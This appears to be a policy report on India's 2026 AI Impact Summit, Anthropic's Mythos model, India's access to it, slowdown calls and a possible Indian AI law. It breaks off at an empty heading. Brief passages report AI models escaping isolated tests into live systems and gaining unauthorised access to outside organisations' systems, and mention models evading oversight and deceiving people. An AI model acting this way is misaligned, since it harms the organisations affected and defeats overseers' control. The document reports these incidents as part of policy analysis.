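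### The event and its announcements

The AI Impact Summit opened on 16 February at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre. Its motto was a Sanskrit phrase that the organisers translated as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". They called its three themes, people, planet and progress, "sutras", the word MeitY had used for the principles in its AI guidelines. Seven working groups prepared the agreements. According to *PM Modi inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), on the prime minister's website, narendramodi.in, the groups covered economic growth and social good, access to AI resources, social inclusion, skills, science, efficient and resilient AI, and "Safe and Trusted AI".

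Earlier summits had been small and by invitation. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) puts attendance at 100 at Bletchley, a little over 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) gives 300,000 for New Delhi. The higher figure may count entries rather than people, so that a student who came on three days would be counted three times. By either count, New Delhi was by far the largest summit, and Brookings describes it as more of a trade show than a policy conference. At least 20 heads of state and government came, according to NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026), but attendees noticed fewer of the senior officials and executives who make policy.

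The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the summit a "grand success" and said it had brought in more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). Singh and colleagues put the investment announcements at over $200 billion. Two Indian conglomerates account for most of either total. Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035, so it will be years before anyone can check whether they spent the money.

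Much of this money is for data centres, which use a lot of electricity and water. Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that Indian data centres' water use will rise from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030, and most of the centres are in cities already short of water. A company can build a data centre in India without a full environmental impact assessment. The summit's response was a set of voluntary principles on efficient AI.

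### The four texts compared

India signed a text at every summit, though not always the best-known one. In Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, but India did not. The next day, India, 26 other countries and the EU signed a longer Ministerial Statement, which is the better comparison for India.

The table uses the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and the Ministerial Statement in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Paris text comes from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) and the New Delhi text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

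| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks", such as help with chemical or biological weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control" | Models that "evade human oversight", deceive people or copy themselves | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
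| Testing | "safety testing" by developers of frontier models | "credible external evaluations" and thresholds for severe risk | "audit", in a list of public-interest projects | Voluntary sharing of "tools, benchmarks and best practices" |
| Binding duties | None | None | None | None |
| Access | "bridging the digital divide" | AI resources for small firms, universities and individuals | "reduce digital divides" | "affordability of and access to AI resources" |
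| Development | Help to "address the development gap" | Joint work with developing countries | "assist developing countries" | "economic and social development" |

The texts changed most between Seoul and Paris. The Seoul ministers described loss of control in more detail than anyone had at Bletchley, and nine months later the Paris statement left it out. Access and development appear in all four texts, and nearly all of the New Delhi declaration is built around them.

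Governments repeated one phrase from Bletchley in a weaker form. In 2023 they said that "deepening our understanding" of AI's potential risks was "especially urgent". In 2026 they said that it "remains important" to deepen their understanding of "potential security aspects".

The New Delhi Declaration also covers present harms less than the earlier summit texts did. The Bletchley Declaration listed fairness, bias, privacy and human oversight among the things governments needed to address, and the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts all mentioned human rights. The New Delhi Declaration mentions none of these. The Bletchley text is therefore more relevant than the Indian one to, for example, a family in Telangana that lost its grain ration because of a faulty computer match. The change was not a move from distant dangers to the ones poor people already face.

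None of the four texts is binding, so the New Delhi summit removed no legal duty. But it ended the practice of governments naming the dangers they had agreed to work on, and it left officials without a recent text to cite when asking a company for test results.

### What word counts can show

Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul Declaration, 6 in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi text. The Bletchley and Paris counts match the number of times those texts use "safe" or "safety". The phrase "AI safety" appears only four times in the Bletchley text. India didn't sign the Seoul Declaration, but it did sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which uses "safe" or "safety" about 25 times.

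The word "safety" appears six times in the Paris statement and not at all in the New Delhi declaration. Diplomats argue over single words, so the omission is unlikely to be an accident. But a word count doesn't show what actions a text calls for. Two of the six uses in the Paris statement come from one sentence praising the earlier summits, and Michael Kratsios, the American delegate in New Delhi, used the word four times in a speech that welcomed the move away from safety.

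The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi Declaration, once in the Paris statement, and not at all in the Bletchley or Seoul texts.

### Where safety survived

The working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of resources for testing and using AI in the Global South, according to Singh and colleagues. The declaration has a section on "Secure and Trusted AI" and welcomes a "Trusted AI Commons", which appears to be the same project with the word "safety" removed. The project could still be useful. For example, a health ministry that wants to try out a medical chatbot could start from tests another country has already written.

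Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Sarvam, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised figures on how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs and skills. They also agreed to improve testing of their models in neglected languages and cultures. Vaishnaw said the promises reflected "a shared vision for inclusive and responsible AI", according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

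These promises are much less demanding than they sound. Anthropic already published data on how people use its models, so the first required little new work from it. The second may help safety more than its wording suggests, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might not recognise the same request in Santali. But neither covers what a company should do if its model turns out to be dangerous. At Bletchley, countries and companies had agreed that states would test new models before release, and in Seoul sixteen companies had made voluntary commitments specifically on frontier safety.

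The International AI Safety Report probably contained the summit's fullest discussion of frontier risk. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, presented the latest edition in New Delhi. According to Brookings, it covers tests for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a company decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain level of danger. It also acknowledges that many of the tests are immature. The Seoul ministers had noted the report's interim version in their statement and looked forward to the final one, but the New Delhi Declaration does not mention the report.

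Much of the other safety discussion took place at panels and side events. A group called AI Safety Connect took part, and a panel at the summit discussed how developers report their safety practices under a voluntary code that the G7 group of rich democracies drew up in 2023. Alanoca and Okolo see events outside the main programme as a growing refuge for people who work on AI ethics and safety. Side events keep the discussion going, but prime ministers don't usually attend them.

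### Modi's speeches

Prime Minister Narendra Modi presented MANAV, an acronym that spells the Hindi word for "human", in his opening speech on 19 February. The letters stand for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive AI, and "valid and legitimate" AI. Under accountable governance he asked for transparent rules and robust oversight, and by "valid" he meant lawful and verifiable. If these standards were applied, Telangana's ration-card software, whose code the state refused to release, would fail at least two of the five.

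Modi also said that some people see fear (*bhay* in Hindi) in AI and others see fortune (*bhagya*), and that India sees fortune. He added in Hindi that the fearful always talk that way, a remark the English summary on his website omits. But in the same speech he compared AI to nuclear power, which had brought both destruction and benefits, and called for labels on AI-generated content and for the protection of children.

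At the leaders' plenary, Modi went further and called for a "glass box" in place of a black box, according to PMIndia's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He wanted the safety rules that companies set for their systems to be visible and verifiable. This is simpler than the problem people usually mean when they call AI a black box, which is that nobody can fully follow how a large model reaches its answers. Companies could publish their rules quickly, but verifying that a model obeys them is harder because outsiders need access to the model, and India's AI Safety Institute has no legal power to demand it.

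He then described the "paper clip problem", a thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips uses up all the world's resources to make them. The machine does this because its goal leaves out everything else people value, not out of malice. Modi concluded that humans must always set the direction of the technology. People who worry about losing control of AI would agree, but would ask how humans could correct a machine more capable than themselves. Still, his choice of example suggests that he wasn't trying to keep the subject out of the summit.

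### What Altman and Amodei said

The most alarming predictions in New Delhi came from the heads of two AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the world might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). He also said that by the end of 2028 data centres might hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do, though he added that OpenAI could be wrong.

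Altman's main fear was that one company or country would control the technology, which he said "could lead to ruin". He preferred to spread control widely, accepting that "some things are going to go wrong", to avoid a single enormous failure. He expected that capable open-source biology models could help people make new pathogens, and said societies would need defences against that. He also said the world urgently needed safeguards, and might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to coordinate work on AI.

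His warning about open biology models conflicts with an argument Modi made the same day, that open, shared code lets millions of young people make AI better and safer. Modi is right about ordinary software faults, because more of them are found when more people look. His argument is much weaker for a model that can help design a pathogen, because the developer can't take the model back once people have downloaded it.

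Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to surpass most humans at most mental tasks within "a small number of years". He has called this "a country of geniuses in a data center", meaning many AI agents that are more capable than most people and can work together at superhuman speed. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026), he said he was concerned about AI models acting on their own in harmful ways, misuse by individuals and governments, and job losses. In a separate conversation, he said that AI systems had to be predictable and remain under human control, according to Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026).

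Amodei also offered to work with India on testing models for safety and security risks. This was the most practical safety proposal in either speech, because it would give India's AI Safety Institute access to models that it can't demand itself.

Both men had commercial reasons to be in New Delhi. Altman said that more than 100 million Indians used ChatGPT every week, and Anthropic had just opened an office in Bengaluru and announced a partnership with Infosys. According to Alanoca and Okolo, the journalist Karen Hao, who also spoke at the summit, said that Altman supports only the most cosmetic regulation. If so, the declaration looks odder, because companies that sell AI were willing to name dangers that governments left out.

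### India's choice, the turn in Paris or American pressure

India clearly chose to emphasise development, but it probably didn't start out wanting to remove every mention of safety. If it had, the subject should be weakest in the documents and speeches that India controlled by itself. Access and development did dominate India's plans, and only one of the seven working groups was about safety. But that group had "safe" in its name, as does the safety programme of the IndiaAI Mission. India had also announced an AI Safety Institute a year earlier, just before Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from the names of theirs. The word disappeared instead from the text that India negotiated with other governments.

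Most of the shift away from safety was already visible at the Paris summit in February 2025, when references to catastrophic harm and loss of control had disappeared. India bears some responsibility for this because it co-chaired that summit, as the heading of the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows. But the statement still called for "safe" AI, mentioned human rights and praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, so the Paris summit doesn't account for the later omission of these points.

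American pressure explains these later losses best. If it was the cause, the text should have lost whatever Washington disliked, and the United States should have signed it. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement, and Vice President J.D. Vance wanted the conversation there to move from safety to opportunity. In New Delhi, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and objected to a focus on "safety and speculative risks" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He singled out the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a forum that keeps up a "general atmosphere of fear". The Paris statement had reaffirmed its signatories' commitment to that dialogue. The New Delhi Declaration, which the United States signed, omits that commitment.

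India did not need to cut these passages to get China to sign, since China had signed both the Bletchley and Paris texts, which included safety and human rights. Britain's signature is harder to explain. Britain had declined to sign the Paris statement partly because it thought the text was unclear about global governance and weak on national security, and the New Delhi text is no clearer about governance.

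American pressure can't explain everything, however. The Trump administration had been in office for only three weeks when the Paris summit opened, and it didn't get a text it was willing to sign. The evidence of such pressure in New Delhi is circumstantial. An early draft or a negotiator's account could show whether American officials asked for the cuts or Indian officials made them before being asked. If Indian officials acted first, India would still have chosen to give up some words in exchange for the American signature that France had failed to get.

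Kratsios welcomed the summits' progress from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but doubted that the new names were "much more than cosmetic".

### The host's defence

MeitY's S. Krishnan said India deliberately opened the summit to the public so that more people could hear leading thinkers on AI, according to Brookings. India also points to the number of countries that accepted its declaration. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the government announced 88 endorsements on 21 February. These came from 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026).

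More countries joined later, and the official list now has 92 names, comprising 90 countries, the EU and a United Nations fund for agricultural development. It includes twelve African countries, compared with three at Bletchley, but not Nigeria or South Africa, which both endorsed the Paris statement. The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel are all on the list, which suggests that the text contained few demanding commitments.

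India's defence is strongest on the summit's agenda. Most countries will never build a frontier model, but they need to know whether AI can help their farmers and clinics, and at what price. Singh and colleagues say the summit established that reaching such people is a legitimate aim of international cooperation and need not wait until safety questions are settled. Carnegie India, where they work, advised one of the working groups, so it was not a neutral observer. But even DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), which criticises the declaration, calls India's focus on health, farming and education a "useful corrective" to talk of existential risk and corporate competition.

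This is a good reason to add access and development to the agenda, but not to remove safety. India had already signed the Seoul ministerial statement, in which ministers called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" and gave each its own section. A country that imports its AI also has a practical interest in safety, because it will rely on other people's tests.

### The critics' case

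DFRLab complains of "gaping silences" in the declaration, which has no enforceable safety standards, no shared research agenda, and no way to deal with known harms such as bias, misuse of surveillance and lost jobs. DFRLab acknowledges that its criticism about enforcement applies to all four summits. Its more telling point is that the declaration leaves out both the Global Dialogue and a new scientific panel on AI, the two bodies that the United Nations had set up to do this work. Poorer countries have more reason than rich ones to want such bodies, because they can't easily evaluate frontier models by themselves.

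Alanoca and Okolo are more concerned with who took part. They report that civil society groups were absent from the main discussions on the day executives from big technology companies attended. The summit's only all-women panel got the last session of the last day, in a distant room. The dates also overlapped with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

They are right that admitting hundreds of thousands of people is different from letting them influence the result. An engineering student who walks around an exhibition has more access than at Bletchley, but no more say over the declaration. When companies set most of the agenda, the questions they find awkward are likely to get less time, whether about frontier models or welfare software.

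The Global AI Impact Commons, one of the summit's main products, has a similar weakness. It is an online collection of successful AI projects, with details of what each one cost and required, so that other countries can copy them. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courts that is now being tested in Africa. Officials who read only about successes will overestimate their own chances. Singh and colleagues, whose institution contributed to the collection, suggest adding "failure stories" about projects that harmed users or that governments abandoned. Telangana's ration-card system would be an obvious candidate.

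### Indian debate after the summit

Indian scholars kept writing about AI safety after the summit. Singh and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that governments needed to negotiate and test an international mechanism for dealing with AI's risks. They suggested that Switzerland, the next host, should explore a shared institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, to carry out independent audits of AI models. Chiranjib Sen's essay on superintelligence and Carnegie India's interview with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar came out in the same month. Three items are too few to establish a trend, but they show that people who follow AI policy in India could discuss safety after the summit much as they had before.

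It is harder to tell whether newspaper coverage changed. The two large studies of Indian coverage end in October 2024, when extinction was already a minor theme. Reports from the summit covered both sides of the argument, since the agencies that carried Modi's line about fortune also carried Chinmay Pandya's warning that AI could be humanity's final invention. Measuring the summit's effect would require comparing coverage from before and after February 2026, preferably in Hindi and other Indian languages as well as English.

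Government policy gave more weight to risk after the summit. In December 2025 the government said India didn't yet need a general AI law, but by October 2026 it had changed its mind. Officials seem to have been reacting to new models such as Anthropic's Mythos, however, rather than to what the summit's declaration included or omitted.

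## Whether frontier risk matters to a country that builds no frontier models

Indians who give frontier risk a low priority argue that India can't slow down the companies building the most capable models, so a cautious India would lose the benefits of AI and still face the dangers. They seldom claim that the models are harmless. Amitabh Kant, a former head of NITI Aayog, thinks India doesn't need the biggest models and should use AI for development, according to Open Magazine's *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win the AI Race*. People who give the risk a high priority reply that harm crosses borders. More than a billion Indians rely on digital systems for payments and identity, and India has no control over the models that attackers might use against those systems.

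Both sides could be right about the facts, since a country can be badly exposed to a danger and have little power over it. They disagree about whether India can do anything useful, and what it would have to give up to do so. The best test so far is Claude Mythos, because Indian officials had to decide quickly whether they needed to respond to an American company's model.

### Mythos and the meeting of 23 April

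On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

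Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* calls Mythos a model built specifically for cybersecurity, but Anthropic says it is a general-purpose model whose hacking ability comes from its skill at coding and reasoning. This matters for India because it means any company that builds a much better programming assistant may end up with a similar model.

Within about two weeks, officials at India's central bank had discussed Mythos with the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England, according to *RBI in talks with global regulators, banks to review Mythos risks* (2026), a Reuters story in Asia Insurance Post. On 23 April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, and the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, met the heads of India's commercial banks. Senior officials from the central bank, CERT-In (the government's computer emergency team) and the National Payments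 Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, also attended, according to Lokmat Times' *Sitharaman holds meeting with banks on emerging threats linked to AI models* (2026).

Sitharaman called the threat from the latest model "unprecedented". News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026) lists what she asked for:

- The Indian Banks' Association should set up a joint system for responding to attacks.
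- Banks should hire the best cybersecurity professionals and specialist agencies they can find.
- They should report anything suspicious to CERT-In and other authorities immediately.
- They should take precautions now to protect their systems, customers' data and money.
- Banks and agencies should share information about threats in real time.

This advice was sensible, but most of it would have been so before Mythos too. Officials also said bank systems remained secure for the time being, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In*. Sitharaman admitted after the meeting that "not much is known" about Mythos and said India needed "something new, something far more versatile" to counter such threats, Outlook Business reported.

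The meeting is good evidence that frontier risk matters to India in at least one form. UPI carries hundreds of millions of payments a day, so even a short failure would disrupt many lives. Centralised systems have an advantage, because one team at NPCI can repair a flaw that would otherwise affect every bank. But many banks run their own old software, which NPCI can't repair.

### How a warning became a request for access

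Indian companies had started asking for access to Mythos before the ministers met. By 17 April, three payment firms (Razorpay, Pine Labs and Paytm's owner, One97 Communications) had asked Anthropic to let them use it to test their own systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). NPCI wanted early access too, along with a small number of banks.

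Indian firms reasoned that a model able to find the flaws in a payment app is most dangerous to the app's owner if someone else uses it first. Anthropic's alarming description of the model therefore gave them more reason to want it.

No Indian company was on the first list for access to Anthropic's Mythos. Nasscom wrote to Anthropic to ask for places, pointing out that software from Indian firms supports systems around the world, according to Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic's Mythos Despite Security Concerns*. The government raised the matter with Washington and reportedly wanted to avoid helping only some companies get access.

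A warning that increases demand for a company's product deserves some suspicion, especially as Anthropic filed confidentially on 1 June to sell shares to the public. But the early users' results suggest that the ability was real. They had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by then, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The Financial Times reported that India was one of those countries. Free Press Journal reported that a few Indian government and private-sector bodies received access, but nobody disclosed their names.

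### The American order and Modi's speech in Evian

Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and Mythos 5 mostly for vetted organisations, according to DW. Within days the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). They stayed off for almost three weeks.

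Indian officials had spent two months seeking access, and now saw that the US government might withdraw it overnight. The Indian government asked NITI Aayog to identify gaps in India's AI strategy and recommend ways to make the country more self-reliant, according to Rakshit Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*.

On 17 June, four days after news of the shutdown, Prime Minister Modi spoke about AI at the G7 summit in Evian, France. In the text on PMIndia, he turned India's request into a general principle, saying that no country could be truly secure in cyberspace unless all were, so access to advanced models should be "broad and inclusive". He then made a narrower request, that "democratic nations" should have such models to protect their critical systems.

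These two positions don't fit together well. If everyone's security depends on everyone else's, a poor country with an authoritarian government needs protection too, and many countries in the Global South would fail a strict test of democracy. Modi probably chose the narrower wording because it suited his hosts and was easier for Washington to accept.

He also asked for AI systems that are "safe-by-design" and for common standards and testing, modelled on the worldwide rules for civil aviation and shipping. Safety was therefore prominent in Modi's proposals, four months after India had hosted a summit whose declaration left the word out. An airline has to meet aviation rules before it can fly passengers, but Modi did not say whether a country should have to meet any standard before it receives a model like Mythos. He also proposed no rule about what governments should do with the flaws they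 find. A security agency could report a flaw so that everyone can fix it, or keep it secret and use it for spying.

In July, after the speech, S. Krishnan of MeitY said that India was still negotiating for access and that American export controls were a hurdle, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). It is unclear how this fits with the report that some Indian government bodies had received access in June. The negotiations may have concerned other bodies, or the American order may have interrupted the arrangement.

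In the meantime CERT-In had set up a "war room" to test software with other models, which Krishnan said offered 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities. This figure is hard to interpret, but if it means that these models find 60 to 70 of every 100 flaws that Mythos would find, the flaws they miss are probably the hardest to spot, and an attacker with a better model could still exploit them.

CERT-In got access to Mythos in early November, seven months after the announcement. Ministry sources said it would start slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*.

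### Does access reduce the risk or spread it?

Access to Mythos helps India most with software that nobody outside the country will check. When Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw, Indian banks can install the fix without using Mythos themselves. But an American company has little reason to examine a state welfare portal or the software of a small Indian bank.

Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and fixing flaws rather than finding them. The first 50 or so partners found an average of about 200 serious flaws each. An Indian bank with 200 such flaws would need 20 weeks to fix them at ten a week, or nearly a year at four a week.

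The speed matters because Anthropic expected in June that many rivals would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. A bank that needed 20 weeks for repairs would have finished in October, before that period began, if it had started in early June, but would still be making them in March if it had to wait until November. Early access is therefore very useful, but only to organisations with enough engineers to act on the results.

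Wider access also creates more opportunities for misuse. Suppose each organisation with access had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of letting a criminal or a dishonest employee use the model. The chance of at least one such incident in a year would be about 5 per cent with 50 organisations and about 18 per cent with 200. Anthropic could limit the damage by cutting off the account, as long as the model stayed on servers the company controlled.

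Keeping Mythos in as few places as possible is safest for everyone else, but it gives India the least control. In the spring, officials pressed Anthropic to host its Claude models in India, arguing that banks, telecom companies and other sensitive sectors can't depend on systems abroad, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*. Their argument was reasonable, since a bank that sends its software abroad for testing may also reveal its weaknesses. But every additional place that holds a copy of Mythos is another target for thieves.

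CERT-In's approach is a reasonable compromise. It uses limited data in an isolated environment, and CERT-In plans to expand only if early tests are useful. Giving a few competent defenders access probably reduces India's risk. Modi's case for giving the model to every democracy is weaker, because some governments would lack the staff to fix what they found and might not guard the model well.

### What a large market can get

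India has some influence over AI companies as a customer. It accounted for 5.8 per cent of Anthropic's customer base in 2025, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*. By August 2026, a few months after officials pressed for local hosting, Anthropic was processing Indian customers' requests on rented servers in India. The service covers Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, according to Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home In India*, but not Mythos.

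In December Anthropic announced a laboratory in India to apply AI to citizen services and scientific research. Its first projects could include government portals, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026). The government deserves only part of the credit for these concessions, because Anthropic also wants Indian banks and companies as customers.

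Market size helped India much less in getting access to the restricted model. New Zealand, with about five million people, joined the programme in the same expansion as India, and most of the other countries in that group were American allies. India's access depended on negotiations with the US government, which doesn't need Indian customers the way Anthropic does.

India also has some leverage because it can threaten to buy elsewhere. During the June shutdown, some developers moved to cheaper Chinese models, and the American start-up Lindy switched all of its Claude traffic to DeepSeek. An Indian company could do the same for ordinary work. The threat is weaker when India wants a capability that only one or two companies have. Using Chinese models to look for flaws in Indian payment systems would also raise security worries.

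None of this gave India any say in whether Anthropic trained Mythos. A large market can influence where a company processes data and what it offers locally, but there is no sign yet that it can influence how fast the company builds more capable models.

### Indian answers to the calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. He wrote that people would lose AI's benefits if nobody built it, but that "building it too fast is reckless" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*, 2026). He proposed three steps to keep safety measures ahead of AI's advances (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, 2026). Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, backed him.

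Indian ministers do not seem to have replied directly. BRICS leaders had just met in New Delhi, and in their declaration they called for access, safety and cooperation, but not for restraint on frontier models.

Most analysts who commented said India was in a different position. Those in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) considered wider use of AI, and managing its consequences, a more immediate concern for a country not yet at the frontier. Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026) argued that India should build computing power, models and safeguards while foreign companies debated a slowdown. Ravi Kumar S, the head of Cognizant, opposed a slowdown for everyone in his TIME essay *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026).

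Another objection was that a slowdown wouldn't work. One person quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?* (Das, 2026) said that "if the US stops then maybe China will go ahead". This is a strong argument against the United States stopping alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that includes China and lets inspectors check whether each side complies. Nobody has shown that such an agreement is achievable, though India at least meets China regularly through BRICS.

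Other Indian writers took the warnings more seriously. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspected that the executives might be serving their own interests but thought that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Their position is more careful than much of the Indian reaction to the 2023 extinction warnings.

In *Ahimsa against extinction* (Business Standard, 2026; *ahimsa* means non-violence), Ajay Kumar made the fullest argument that frontier risk matters to India because the country is exposed to it. He wrote that "capability may be concentrated, but the consequences are universal", so countries outside the United States and China need a voice. He suggested that India set capability thresholds, with stricter testing and oversight for more capable models, much as laboratories follow stricter rules for more dangerous germs. He also wants the IndiaAI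 Mission to fund the testing skills this would require.

Kumar is right that India doesn't have to build a dangerous model to suffer from one. But his thresholds would only partly help because, like the certification Chiranjib Sen proposes, they would apply only in India. A criminal abroad could still use a banned model to attack an Indian bank. Kumar's call for countries to cooperate on checking models and sharing information fits the problem better.

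*BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (Mithun MK, 2026) bases a similar case on recent accidents instead of extinction. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is a tiny proportion, but companies run many tests, and these models reached other people's systems.

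He wants India to open talks with the United States, China and other leading countries on a temporary slowdown, with independent inspectors inside the companies and a fixed date for review. He points out that Modi's government had not publicly argued that some technical progress may need to slow. The government could ask for both access and restraint, but so far it has put its effort into access.

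### Who would bear the cost of a slowdown?

If AI tools work, India would lose a lot by delaying their use, but it could still use today's models if the next frontier model were delayed. People who say India can't accept a slowdown often treat these two delays as the same. Nandan Nilekani says the hard part is getting institutions to use AI. A year without more capable models would give those institutions time to catch up.

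A pause at the frontier would still have drawbacks. It might delay new medicines and other discoveries, which would hurt patients in India as much as patients elsewhere. It might also delay models that handle Indian languages better. These losses are hard to estimate, partly because nobody knows which discoveries a pause would delay.

IT services firms might gain from a slowdown in AI progress, at least for a while. The brokerage Kotak Institutional Equities expected AI to cut the industry's growth by 3 to 3.5 percentage points a year and said Mythos made this estimate more realistic. On services revenue of $149 billion, that is about $5 billion in the first year. Slower progress would give firms longer to retrain people, which may be one reason Indian IT shares rose after the September calls. Banks would also have more time to fix their software before more attackers had tools like Mythos.

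How much restrictions on frontier AI would hurt India depends heavily on their terms. If companies stopped releasing their best models but kept using them internally, they would keep the benefits and India would get none. A limit on how much computing anyone could use might also block Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model, even though it may be far less capable than existing American models. A limit based on dangerous capabilities would be better for India because developers who are behind could still catch up.

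Mithun MK therefore wants any pause to come with wider access to AI, public computing power and support for local languages. Under those conditions, India would give up very little in the near term, and most of the losses would fall on the companies at the frontier. But those companies and their governments would have to agree, and India's experience with Mythos suggests that it would have to negotiate for each condition.

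## Whether India needs an AI law

In December 2025 India's government said it did not need a general AI law, but by October 2026 it had reversed its position. By early December 2026 it still had not published a consultation paper, so Indians were debating the law without a draft.

### How the government changed its position

On 11 June 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told a news agency that he saw "a requirement for a new law" because the IT Act of 2000 came from a very different world (exchange4media, *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw*). On 3 July S. Krishnan of the IT ministry (MeitY) said that "the time is getting right" for AI regulation (Kumar 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). On 9 July he said the ministry would start consulting people and drafting (Nadkarni 2026, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*).

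On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month and called safety "the most important point" (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). He said the paper would "form the basis for the regulations on AI" (Aryan, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, 2026). On 23 October he said AI's risks had crossed a threshold that called for a law, but he now promised the paper only in the "coming weeks" (Hindustan Times, *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*, 2026).

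The consultation paper's original deadline passed on 8 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation and noted global concerns about AI and encryption, which protects digital payments and much else. The explanation is plausible, since a paper drafted in October could look dated by December. But developers release new models every few weeks, so the same reason could justify waiting indefinitely. A government committee on AI and copyright has also missed its deadline. It promised its second working paper by February 2026 but had not prepared it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

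The change was less abrupt than it appeared in the October headlines. In September 2025 Vaishnaw had said that the government could later legislate the parts of its AI framework needed for citizens' safety (The Week's *India's AI safety push* (2025)). He has also said that when regulation and innovation conflict, "we consciously tilt towards innovation" (Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI*). A government can hold both views, but it must eventually decide when a risk is serious enough to favour regulation.

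### What may have prompted the change

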